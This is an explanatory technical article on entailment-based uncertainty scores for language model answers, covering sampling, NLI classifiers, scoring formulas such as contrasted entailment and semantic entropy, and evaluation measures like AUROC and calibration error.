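# Entailment-based uncertainty scores for short and multi-sentence language model answers

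## Sampled answers, entailment and how an uncertainty score is tested

Entailment-based uncertainty scores estimate how reliable a large language model's answers are. To compute one, a program gives the model the same prompt several times and passes the answers, two at a time, to a second, much smaller model, which estimates whether one answer follows from the other. The reliability estimate rises when answers support each other and falls when they conflict or have little to do with each other.

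Uncertainty scores are needed because language models produce fluent text whether or not it is true. Researchers call false or unsupported output hallucination. Fact-checking against a database catches some hallucinations, but only on topics the database covers. A score built from repeated answers needs no database and works on models available only through a commercial interface. Much of the early work, from 2023, dealt with answers of a few words. Newer methods score individual sentences or claims in answers hundreds of words long.

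### Sampling, and the trouble with token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. A user normally sees one of them. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. Sampling several answers to the same prompt can therefore give different results, which roughly show how spread out the distribution is.

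The original answer is the one being scored, and the samples are further answers to the same prompt. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, produced the original answer at temperature 0 and drew 20 samples at temperature 1. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, drew ten samples per question from each of five models. They also varied the number of samples and found negligible gains beyond five. Sampling needs some randomness because samples drawn at temperature 0 come out the same, which leaves no differences to compare.

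The probability a model assigns to its original answer is an unreliable measure of uncertainty, mainly because one meaning can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among them. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of that distribution, a standard measure of spread, is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability, the entropy is still 0.94, even though the model now puts 0.9 on a single meaning. Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before taking the entropy gives 0.33, a quantity that Kuhn and colleagues named semantic entropy. Length also affects the original answer's probability, because each extra token multiplies it by another number below one, so a long answer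 ends up improbable even when it is sound.

White-box methods need a model's internal numbers, while black-box methods need only its text. Many commercial interfaces return only text, which rules out white-box methods. This was still a problem in the 2026 experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, who had to leave out the baseline that used token probabilities for Llama 4 because the interface did not expose them.

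However, scores based on token probabilities usually did better than comparisons between samples in the benchmark of *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty methods. The benchmark covered two models with 7 billion parameters each and graded outputs by their similarity to a reference text, which is a looser test than checking whether an answer is right.

### Natural language inference

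Comparing samples word by word would bring back the Paris problem, so the comparison has to be based on meaning. Most of these methods use natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. Entailment means that if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true, and contradiction means that it must be false. Neutral covers every other case.

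The usual training set is MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 labelled pairs. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, showed crowdworkers a sentence from one of ten kinds of English text and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. For the test portion, four more people then labelled each pair. These three pairs come from the corpus:

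| Premise | Hypothesis | Final label | Labels from the four extra annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment | Four entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral | Three neutral, one entailment |
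| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction | Three contradiction, one neutral |

The disagreements in the last column are typical. All the annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs, and an individual label matched the majority label 88.7% of the time. A classifier trained on such data learns an imprecise boundary around the neutral class. The premises are also short, averaging 22 words, and a whole sampled answer can be far longer.

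Internally the classifier produces three raw numbers, or logits, one per class. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. With E, N and C for the three logits,

probability of entailment = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(N) + exp(C)).

Logits of 3, 1 and −1, for example, become 0.867 for entailment, 0.117 for neutral and 0.016 for contradiction. The first is the entailment probability, which every score discussed here uses. It measures how two texts relate, not whether either is true, so two answers that both name Rome as the capital of France entail each other.

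Most studies use a classifier from the DeBERTa family. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced the design, reports that the "large" version has 24 layers, is comparable in size to a 336-million-parameter model, and labels 91.1% of MultiNLI's development pairs correctly. That is about the highest accuracy the human labels allow. (Kuhn and colleagues put its size at 1.5 billion parameters, but that figure belongs to a bigger version with 48 layers.) A small model suffices because recognising that one sentence follows from another is much easier than answering the question, and does not require the correct answer. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that the classifier compares a pair in less time than the main model takes to generate one token.

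### Uncertainty and confidence

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes between uncertainty and confidence, which many papers use as opposites. Uncertainty, written U(x), depends only on the question x and the model, and measures how widely the possible answers spread. Confidence, written C(x, s), measures how well a particular answer s is supported.

They illustrate this with the normal distribution, the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its variance, σ², measures uncertainty. For a single prediction y, the negative z-score, −|y − μ| / σ, can measure confidence. It is zero at the centre of the curve and falls as y moves away from it. For example, if a temperature forecast has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the variance is 4 regardless of the prediction, but the confidence is −0.5 for a prediction of 21 degrees and −3 for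 a prediction of 26.

The same holds for text. Suppose a model is asked ten times which city had Zeus as its patron god, and it answers Olympia nine times and Corinth once. The question has a single uncertainty score, which is fairly low, but only the Olympia answers deserve high confidence. Anyone who accepted all ten answers because of the low score would also accept Corinth. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found that scores for individual answers generally predicted correctness better than scores for the whole question.

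Uncertainty in this sense also includes variation in the answers that comes from the question. Lin and colleagues use the example of asking in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible answers, since the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

### The consistency assumption

Treating agreement among samples as a sign of truth assumes that a model answers consistently when it has learned a fact and inconsistently when it hasn't. Manakul and colleagues motivate this assumption with the way a model continues a sentence. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of the name is likely to put a high probability on "footballer", so nearly every sample will contain the word. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be almost equal across professions, so the samples will name different professions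 and most will be wrong.

An answer can contain some claims that stay the same across samples and others that vary. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows sampled answers about the pharaoh Ramesses IV that consistently place him third in Egypt's 20th Dynasty but disagree about the years of his reign. If claims that recur across samples are more likely to be correct, his place in the dynasty is probably right and the dates are suspect.

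It is plausible that a model's sampled answers vary more when it is wrong, but experiments have to test this assumption. It can fail because a model may repeat a mistake learned from its training text in every sample, or because a question with several good answers can produce varied samples that are all correct.

### How researchers test a score

Testing an uncertainty score requires answers known to be right or wrong. For short answers, researchers compare the output with a reference answer, often using another language model. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this, and its accuracy was about 0.95 in a manual check.

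Longer answers are rarely right or wrong as a whole. The standard tool for scoring them is FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. It breaks an answer into atomic claims (short statements of one fact each) and checks each against a reference source, usually the Wikipedia article on the subject. The share of claims that the source supports is the answer's factual precision. If a biography contains 20 claims and Wikipedia supports 15, its factual precision is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues cite an error rate below 2% for the automatic version, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments in their own small annotation study. FActScore doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography consisting of one supported claim scores a perfect 1. It also counts a true claim as an error if the reference article lacks it.

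The most common measure based on these labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For example, three correct and two incorrect answers make six correct-incorrect pairs. If the correct answer has the higher score in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, so a score that carries no information gets 0.5, and one that perfectly separates correct from incorrect answers gets 1. For an uncertainty score, AUROC is the chance that the incorrect answer has the higher score, with ties again counted as half.

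AUROC needs a yes-or-no label for each item, which suits short answers and single claims. A whole biography with a factual precision of 0.75 is only partly correct, so researchers instead compute the correlation between score and factual precision across many answers. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. An uncertainty score should correlate negatively with factual precision. Zhang and colleagues call an absolute value above 0.9 very strong, 0.7 to 0.9 strong, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and 0.3 to 0.5 weak. A strong correlation can somewhat overstate how good a score is. Zhang and colleagues also found that models write less accurately, and with more uncertainty, about people who rarely appear in Wikipedia, so a score that only detected obscure names would show some correlation too.

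Both AUROC and Spearman's coefficient look only at order. Calibration concerns the values themselves: among answers with a confidence of 0.8, are about 80% correct? The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Order and calibration can come apart completely. Imagine five answers, four of them correct, and two ways of scoring them:

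| | Confidence of the four correct answers | Confidence of the wrong answer | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.45 each | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Score B | 0.80 each | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |

Score A separates right from wrong perfectly. Its ECE is nevertheless very high, at 0.51, because four fifths of the answers have a gap of 0.55 and the remaining fifth a gap of 0.35. Someone who took 0.45 to mean "probably wrong" would discard every correct answer. Score B is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the error. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues make the same point about constant scores in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026).

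Score A is easier to repair. Given enough answers with known correctness, one can fit a rule that maps 0.45 to nearly 1 and 0.35 to nearly 0, but no such rule can make a constant score rank answers. Entailment scores tend to resemble Score A. Bouchard and colleagues found that most of their claim-level scores were at best moderately calibrated and rarely reached an ECE below 0.1, even where they ranked claims usefully. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) likewise treats methods based on agreement between samples as suited to ranking, because they give a relative signal.

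Published ECE figures for such scores need careful reading because many uncertainty scores do not run from 0 to 1. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) rescales them with the formula confidence = 1 − (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u), where u is the uncertainty of an answer and the extremes come from the observed data. This preserves the ranking of answers by uncertainty, but the least uncertain answer in the data always receives a confidence of 1 and the most uncertain a 0, however accurate the model is. The resulting ECE therefore depends partly on which questions were in the test. Most papers avoid this problem by not measuring calibration. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested scores against correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures.

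Many uses only require an uncertainty score to rank answers. In selective answering, a system withholds the most uncertain answers and passes them to a person or a stronger model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes usefulness in such decisions, rather than a match with true probabilities, as the usual test of an uncertainty score. To measure it, researchers reject a growing share of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the accuracy of the rest. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Lin and colleagues found that keeping the better-scoring half of LLaMA's answers raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

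The area under that curve, AUARC, summarizes performance across all rejection rates, but it depends heavily on the model's accuracy before any answers are rejected. In the same experiments, a random score had an AUARC of 87% for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA and under 9% for the older model OPT on a harder question set. The prediction rejection ratio, which *LM-Polygraph* uses, corrects for this by dividing a score's gain over random rejection by the gain of an ideal score that rejects the worst answers first.

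## The entailment score for one pair of texts

An NLI classifier returns three probabilities for a pair of texts, but an uncertainty score requires one number per pair. Three methods are common for computing that number, and from the same probabilities, one can indicate almost no support and another almost complete support.

Entailment scores depend on which text is the premise. Below, the premise is always the sample, and the hypothesis is the unit, meaning the sentence or atomic claim from the original answer that receives its own score. When the original answer is short, the hypothesis is the whole answer. The classifier therefore estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the sample.

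Papers write the two texts in different orders. Bouchard and colleagues put the sample first in their formulas, while Zhang and colleagues put the sentence first, though both treat the sentence as the hypothesis. A program that swaps the two texts tests whether one sentence entails an entire biography, which is almost never true.

### Three scores from one output

With e, n and c for the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, which add up to 1, the scores are:

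entailment probability = e

non-contradiction probability = 1 − c = e + n

contrasted entailment = e / (e + c)

Lin and colleagues tested the entailment probability and the non-contradiction probability, and used the entailment probability for their main results. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduced BSDetector, a confidence score for models behind commercial interfaces, which is based on the non-contradiction probability. Zhang and colleagues use contrasted entailment in LUQ, and Bouchard and colleagues also attribute that formula to SelfCheckGPT.

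Suppose the original answer gives the length of a pharaoh's reign and a sample doesn't mention it. The classifier might return logits of 1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 2.72, 54.60 and 0.37, which give probabilities of about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.01. The entailment probability is 0.05, the non-contradiction probability is 0.99, and contrasted entailment is 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37), or 0.88.

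The table puts this pair next to three others:

| Logits (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Entailment probability | Non-contradiction probability | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1, 4, −1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| −1, 4, 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| −1, 1, 3 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The scores roughly agree when the classifier clearly finds entailment or contradiction, and differ when it finds neither. The entailment probability counts neutral as no support, while non-contradiction counts it as full support. Contrasted entailment lies between them, or equals both if the neutral probability is zero. It depends only on the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits, so raising the neutral logit from 4 to 10 would leave its value at 0.88.

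This makes contrasted entailment sensitive to very small probabilities. The two middle rows are both about 95% neutral, but one scores 0.88 and the other 0.12 only because the remaining 5% splits differently between entailment and contradiction.

### What a neutral result is worth

Zhang and colleagues drop the neutral class, arguing that neutral sentences generally don't affect whether an answer is factual. For example, a sample that omits the length of the reign is no evidence against the figure in the original answer. They say they measure entailment rather than contradiction because text that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. That reason doesn't apply to their formula. Without the neutral class, the entailment and contradiction shares add up to 1, so each determines the other, and an irrelevant sample can still score 0.88.

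Lin and colleagues give an example in which answers that don't support each other should count as a sign of uncertainty. They asked a model ten times why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The reference answer was close quarters and poor hygiene. The model's answers included "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and the fragment "because they were". These answers are mostly useless but hardly contradict each other, so a score based on non-contradiction indicated low uncertainty, while the same score based on entailment indicated high uncertainty. The entailment probability also performed best overall in their experiments.

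Chen and Mueller wanted a score that reacts only to real conflict between answers, because general similarity measures also react to differences that don't mean the model is unsure, such as extra detail. Such a score suits the school arithmetic problems in two of their four datasets, where two different results contradict each other.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the neutral label covers. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers used a slider to rate how likely a hypothesis was to be true given the premise. They rated 61,597 pairs from SNLI, an older NLI dataset based on image captions. The average rating was 0.93 for pairs labeled entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction.

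One possible compromise is to count neutral as half. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Kernel Language Entropy, an uncertainty score based on a graph of the samples, that counts entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. The value of 0.5 is close to the average human rating for neutral pairs, but the ratings for individual pairs can be far from it. Given that a man is singing into a microphone, the crowdworkers thought it 95% likely that he was performing a song, 84% that he was on stage, 14% that he was in a bar, and 0.6% that he was singing the national anthem in a crowded stadium. All four hypotheses are labelled neutral in SNLI.

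A low entailment probability therefore doesn't mean that the unit is improbable given the sample, only that the sample probably doesn't guarantee it.

Contrasted entailment could in principle recover some of these gradations from the small probabilities left for the other two classes when a pair is neutral. Chen and colleagues provide indirect and only mildly encouraging evidence that a model can learn some of the distinctions people make from ordinary labels, though not all of them. They trained a model on about 500,000 SNLI pairs, replacing each label with the average rating for its class. Its predictions clustered around three values and had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings of individual pairs. Further training on the graded ratings raised the correlation to 0.66, close to the 0.70 achieved by a new set of human ratings.

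In their experiments, a model that saw only the hypothesis still reached a correlation of 0.41, which is more worrying for anyone who uses NLI to measure support. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, and the wording partly reveals the rating. If a classifier learns such patterns, its score for a unit will partly reflect how the unit is phrased, regardless of what the sample contains.

The treatment of neutral should probably depend on the length of the samples. Two short answers to the same question address the same point, so a neutral result often means that they give different answers or that one of them is off topic, which is a reason for doubt. Long answers leave out many true details, and each omission lowers the entailment probability. Ignoring omissions is also a problem, because sampling should expose a detail that appears in the original answer but in none of ten samples, and contrasted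 entailment can still give that detail a high score. Some later methods adapt the treatment of neutral to each sentence.

### Direction, order and the question

One text can entail another without the reverse being true. A model asked where Marie Curie was born might answer "Warsaw" in one sample and "Poland" in another. "Warsaw" entails "Poland", but "Poland" does not entail "Warsaw", since she could have been born elsewhere in the country.

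Suppose the entailment probability is 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Lin and colleagues average the two, which gives 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if the classifier's label is entailment in both directions, so they would treat these as different, just as they would "Warsaw" and "Paris". The average still reflects that the answers are compatible and differ only in detail.

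The strict rule has variants. For one of their measures, Lin and colleagues group answers with what they describe as Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm, but they ignore the neutral class and merge two answers whenever entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. If the pair with logits of 1, 4 and −1 had the same logits in the other direction, Lin and colleagues would merge the two answers, but Kuhn and colleagues would not.

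Testing entailment in both directions makes sense only for texts of the same kind. A full biography can entail a sentence from another biography, but that sentence will not entail the full biography. Scores for units in long answers therefore usually measure only whether a sample entails the unit.

Contradiction has no direction: if one text rules out another, the reverse is also true. A classifier can nevertheless return different contradiction probabilities when the two texts swap places. Chen and Mueller call this positional bias and average over both orders to reduce it. If c and c′ are the contradiction probabilities in the two orders, the NLI term in BSDetector is

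s = ½ [(1 − c) + (1 − c′)].

Averaging the two non-contradiction values removes only noise, because they should be equal. The two entailment values can also differ because the texts differ in content, as with Warsaw and Poland, and averaging hides that difference.

Chen and Mueller found contradiction probabilities unreliable for single-word answers, which are probably rare in NLI training data. They therefore add a term r, which is 1 if the sample and the original answer are identical and 0 otherwise:

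o = 0.8 s + 0.2 r.

If two answers are not identical and the contradiction probability is 0.1 in one order and 0.3 in the other, s is 0.8 and o is 0.64. Answers with different wording cannot have an o above 0.8, even if they mean the same thing. BSDetector averages o over five samples and gives the result a weight of 0.7 in the final confidence score. The remaining 0.3 goes to a score obtained by asking the model whether its answer is correct.

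To test the NLI term, Chen and Mueller replaced it with other measures of similarity and computed the AUROC of the resulting confidence scores:

| Dataset | Word overlap | Non-contradiction alone | Non-contradiction with exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
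| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

NLI helped most on trivia, where the same answer can take many forms. On multiple-choice questions, simple word overlap was clearly better. Adding exact match to the NLI score improved it on all four datasets, so NLI alone is a poor choice where answers are numbers or options from a fixed list.

Short answers also need context. "Paris." is not a statement, so strictly speaking it entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question before each answer. After "What is the capital of France?", the one-word answer entails "The capital of France is Paris." McCabe and colleagues leave the question out, but when they tested uncertainty scores, they told their models to answer in a brief but complete sentence. Such a sentence usually repeats the subject of the question, so the classifier loses less context.

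### How often the classifier agrees with people

Two-way entailment is a stand-in for having the same meaning, and Kuhn and colleagues checked it by hand. They labelled 300 generated answers from each of two question sets according to whether they meant the same. The classifier agreed with them 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. (An appendix to the paper gives the second figure as 95.3%.)

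These figures apply to short, well-formed answers. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 and checked 100 of the classifier's decisions, accuracy fell to 61%. Many of the answers at that temperature were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, too garbled for the classifier to compare reliably.

McCabe and colleagues ran a harder test with 131 questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They drew 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and a human annotator sorted the answers by meaning. They compared this sorting with the groups produced by an NLI classifier, by GPT-4o-mini judging entailment, and by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar embeddings go into the same group. The radius in the table controls how similar the embeddings must be.

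| Method | Agreement on pairs, several meanings | Agreement on pairs, one meaning | Shared information, several meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier, without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Agreement on pairs is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator both place in the same group or both place in different groups. "Several meanings" and "one meaning" refer to how many groups the annotator found for a question. Shared information (normalized mutual information) measures how far one grouping determines the other.

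The small NLI classifier did about as well on pairs as GPT-4o-mini, a much larger language model, although GPT-4o-mini's groups shared more information with the annotator's. Embeddings could come close to both only with a suitable radius.

In the column for questions with one meaning, every disagreement is a pair that the method wrongly split, because the annotator grouped all the answers to each of these questions together. NLI wrongly split 11% of these pairs on average. Such splits make a model look uncertain when it has given the same answer every time. The results come from a single annotator and one answering model, so small differences between the methods mean little.

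### Entailment or factual equivalence

In September 2026, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argued that NLI is the weakest part of these uncertainty scores. They split a score into two parts. A pairwise operator compares every two answers to a question and fills a table of similarities, S. An aggregator, F, turns the table into one uncertainty score:

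U = F(S).

Researchers have proposed many aggregators, but for the operator, which compares two answers, they have mostly used models built for other purposes. Lin and colleagues noticed that their results depended more on the choice of similarity measure than on the choice of aggregator. Hoche and colleagues later argued that the operator should measure factual equivalence, meaning whether two answers state the same fact in reply to the question, regardless of what else they contain.

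They tested existing operators on pairs with a known correct result. In one NLI test, they sampled 20 answers to each question, kept the correct ones and paired the shortest with the longest. A typical pair is "Charles Darwin." and a full sentence that names Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and gives the publication year. Across 1,000 such pairs, the entailment probability averaged over both directions was only 0.29. In another test, they paired correct full-sentence answers with the bare reference answer, such as "Paris", and the average was 0.27.

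Extra detail explains part of the low score, since "Charles Darwin." cannot entail a date. If that were the only problem, the longer answer would almost always entail the shorter one, and the average over the two directions would be near 0.5. The actual mean is 0.29, so the longer answer entailed the shorter one with an average probability of at most 0.58. The classifier evidently performs poorly on fragments as well as on added facts.

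Embeddings had the opposite problem of scoring contradictory answers as similar. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. A standard embedding model gave the pairs of original and changed answers an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1.

The NLI tests used the largest difference in length for each question and included only equivalent pairs, so they do not show how answers that disagree would score. If those answers reliably scored near zero, an average of 0.29 for equivalent pairs would do little harm. The experiments on finding errors are therefore stronger evidence.

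For those, Hoche and colleagues trained their own operator. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions, and a larger model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Each training example combined two correct answers with an incorrect answer to the same question. They trained an embedding model, which reads the question along with each answer, to place the correct answers close together and the incorrect one further away. Although the training relied on correctness labels, the model learned to detect whether two answers agree, even when both are false. Two differently worded claims that Madrid is the capital of France had a similarity of 0.98, about the same as two that named Paris.

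Hoche and colleagues then put this operator into existing uncertainty scores and tested them on six models and six question sets, in 18 combinations. Half of the combinations involved questions about images. Average AUROC rose for every score:

| Uncertainty score | Original operator | AUROC with original operator | AUROC with trained operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | NLI, yes or no | 0.610 | 0.726 |
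| Kernel Language Entropy (heat kernel) | NLI, graded | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Spread of embeddings | Standard embeddings | 0.679 | 0.759 |

Results improved in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the new operator was about 30 times faster. With 20 samples, NLI may need to process 380 ordered pairs, while the embedding model processes each answer once. Leaving the question out lowered the best score's AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742, a small loss that appeared in nearly all the combinations.

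The gains are large and consistent, but not all of them are evidence against entailment itself. Semantic entropy and Kernel Language Entropy used the same NLI classifier, yet Kernel Language Entropy did better by 0.067. It keeps graded probabilities, while semantic entropy makes a yes-or-no decision, so some of the loss probably comes from forcing that decision. The trained operator also had an advantage over the NLI classifier because it had learned from real model answers to factual questions. When Hoche and colleagues trained the same embedding model with incorrect answers taken from other questions, AUROC reached only 0.705. Most of the improvement came from learning to distinguish rival answers to the same question, and an NLI classifier might benefit from such training too.

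Answer style also matters. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with NLI had an average AUROC of 0.58 in these experiments, while Kuhn and colleagues reported 0.83. The models, sampling settings and prompts all differed. Kuhn and colleagues showed their model ten examples with answers of a few words, while Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form. Someone who controls the prompt can avoid part of the problem by asking for answers in a uniform format.

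Factual equivalence is a goal for short answers, which have one key fact each. A claim taken from a biography is never equivalent to a sampled 200-word biography. But the sample only has to contain the claim, and entailment from the sample to the claim measures whether it does.

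## Grouping short answers by meaning: semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses entailment judgments about pairs of sampled answers to compute one score for a question. A program groups the answers that share a meaning, then measures how widely the model's probability spreads over those groups. The score measures uncertainty about the question, not confidence in a particular answer.

### From samples to a score

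The method of Kuhn and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw several answers to the question from the same model. Ten is the usual number.
2. Put the first answer into a group of its own. Take the other answers one by one and compare each with the first member of every existing group. For each comparison, run the NLI classifier in both directions, with the question in front of each answer.
3. If the classifier returns entailment both ways, add the new answer to that group. If this happens for no group, start a new one.
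4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

Comparing each answer with only one member of each existing group limits the number of comparisons. Ten answers take nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all have different meanings.

If P(C) is the probability of group C, the score is

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C),

where the sum runs over all groups. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A single group gives 0, and k equally probable groups give ln k, which is 0.69 nats for two groups and 2.30 for ten.

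Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so P(C) has to come from the samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give two formulas. The version with token probabilities is

P(C) = (sum of p(s) over the sampled answers s in C) / (sum of p(s) over all sampled answers).

Here p(s) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities instead of their product, so that a long answer does not count for less just because it is long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6 instead of 0.36. These values can add up to more than 1, so the formula divides by their total.

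The version for models that return only text, discrete semantic entropy, simply counts:

P(C) = (number of sampled answers in C) / (number of sampled answers).

Estimating each group's probability by counting its answers loses little compared with using token probabilities, because sampling already favours probable answers. McCabe and colleagues compared the two estimates for five models on four question sets. On average, the estimates assigned at most about 5% of the probability to different groups. Token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning turned up early in the sample.

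The 2023 paper used another estimate, the plain average of −ln P(C) over the groups found, which gives a rare group as much weight as a common one. Later papers weight each group by its probability. In the Paris example, where the two groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 1.20 nats, while the weighted average, which is the entropy, is 0.33 nats.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

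Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from CoQA, where the model sees a passage that contains the answer, and 8,000 from TriviaQA, where it has to rely on memory. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. In a manual check of 200 answers, this rule agreed with human grading 89% of the time on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA. The largest model gave these results:

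| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 82% | 51% |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AUROC of entropy without grouping | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of the number of groups | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Average number of groups, correct answers | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Average number of groups, incorrect answers | 1.77 | 3.89 |

Grouping answers by meaning raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 over an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. The number of groups alone, also called the number of semantic sets, can be used as a score too. It came close to semantic entropy on TriviaQA but did much worse on CoQA, perhaps because most CoQA questions produced only one or two groups, so many questions had the same score.

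Semantic entropy worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, since answers sampled at lower temperatures differed too little and those sampled at higher temperatures were less accurate. At high temperatures on CoQA, entropy without grouping performed better than semantic entropy.

Grouping helped far more in the 2024 experiments, which used full-sentence answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets, with 400 test questions from each. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true gave 0.698. A sentence can be worded in many more ways than a phrase, which probably explains much of the larger gain. But the 2024 experiments also differed in using GPT-3.5, instead of the small classifier, to decide which answers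 entailed each other.

The 2024 paper limits its claim to what it calls confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A mistake that a model repeats every time produces low entropy.

High entropy does not show what caused it. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, tried to use total semantic entropy to identify the ambiguous questions in a set of 1,971. Its AUROC was about 0.52, barely better than guessing. They then estimated how much of the entropy would disappear if the user clarified the question, and that part alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67.

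### Where was Marie Curie born?

A small example shows how much depends on the rule for merging. Take four sampled answers to "Where was Marie Curie born?": "Warsaw", "She was born in Warsaw, Poland", "Poland" and "Paris". Under strict two-way entailment, the two answers that name Warsaw form a group, and the other two stand alone. The groups have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so the entropy is

−(½ ln ½ + ¼ ln ¼ + ¼ ln ¼) = 1.04 nats.

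A looser rule merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Farquhar and colleagues used this rule for claims from biographies, because the small classifier missed some true matches. It puts "Poland" with the Warsaw answers:

| Rule | Groups | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Two Warsaw answers; "Poland"; "Paris" | 1.04 |
| Looser | Two Warsaw answers and "Poland"; "Paris" | 0.56 |

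The model's answers are the same in both rows, but one score is almost double the other. A system that withholds answers above 0.8 nats would withhold its answer under the strict rule and give it under the looser one. A cutoff chosen for one rule therefore does not carry over to another rule or another classifier.

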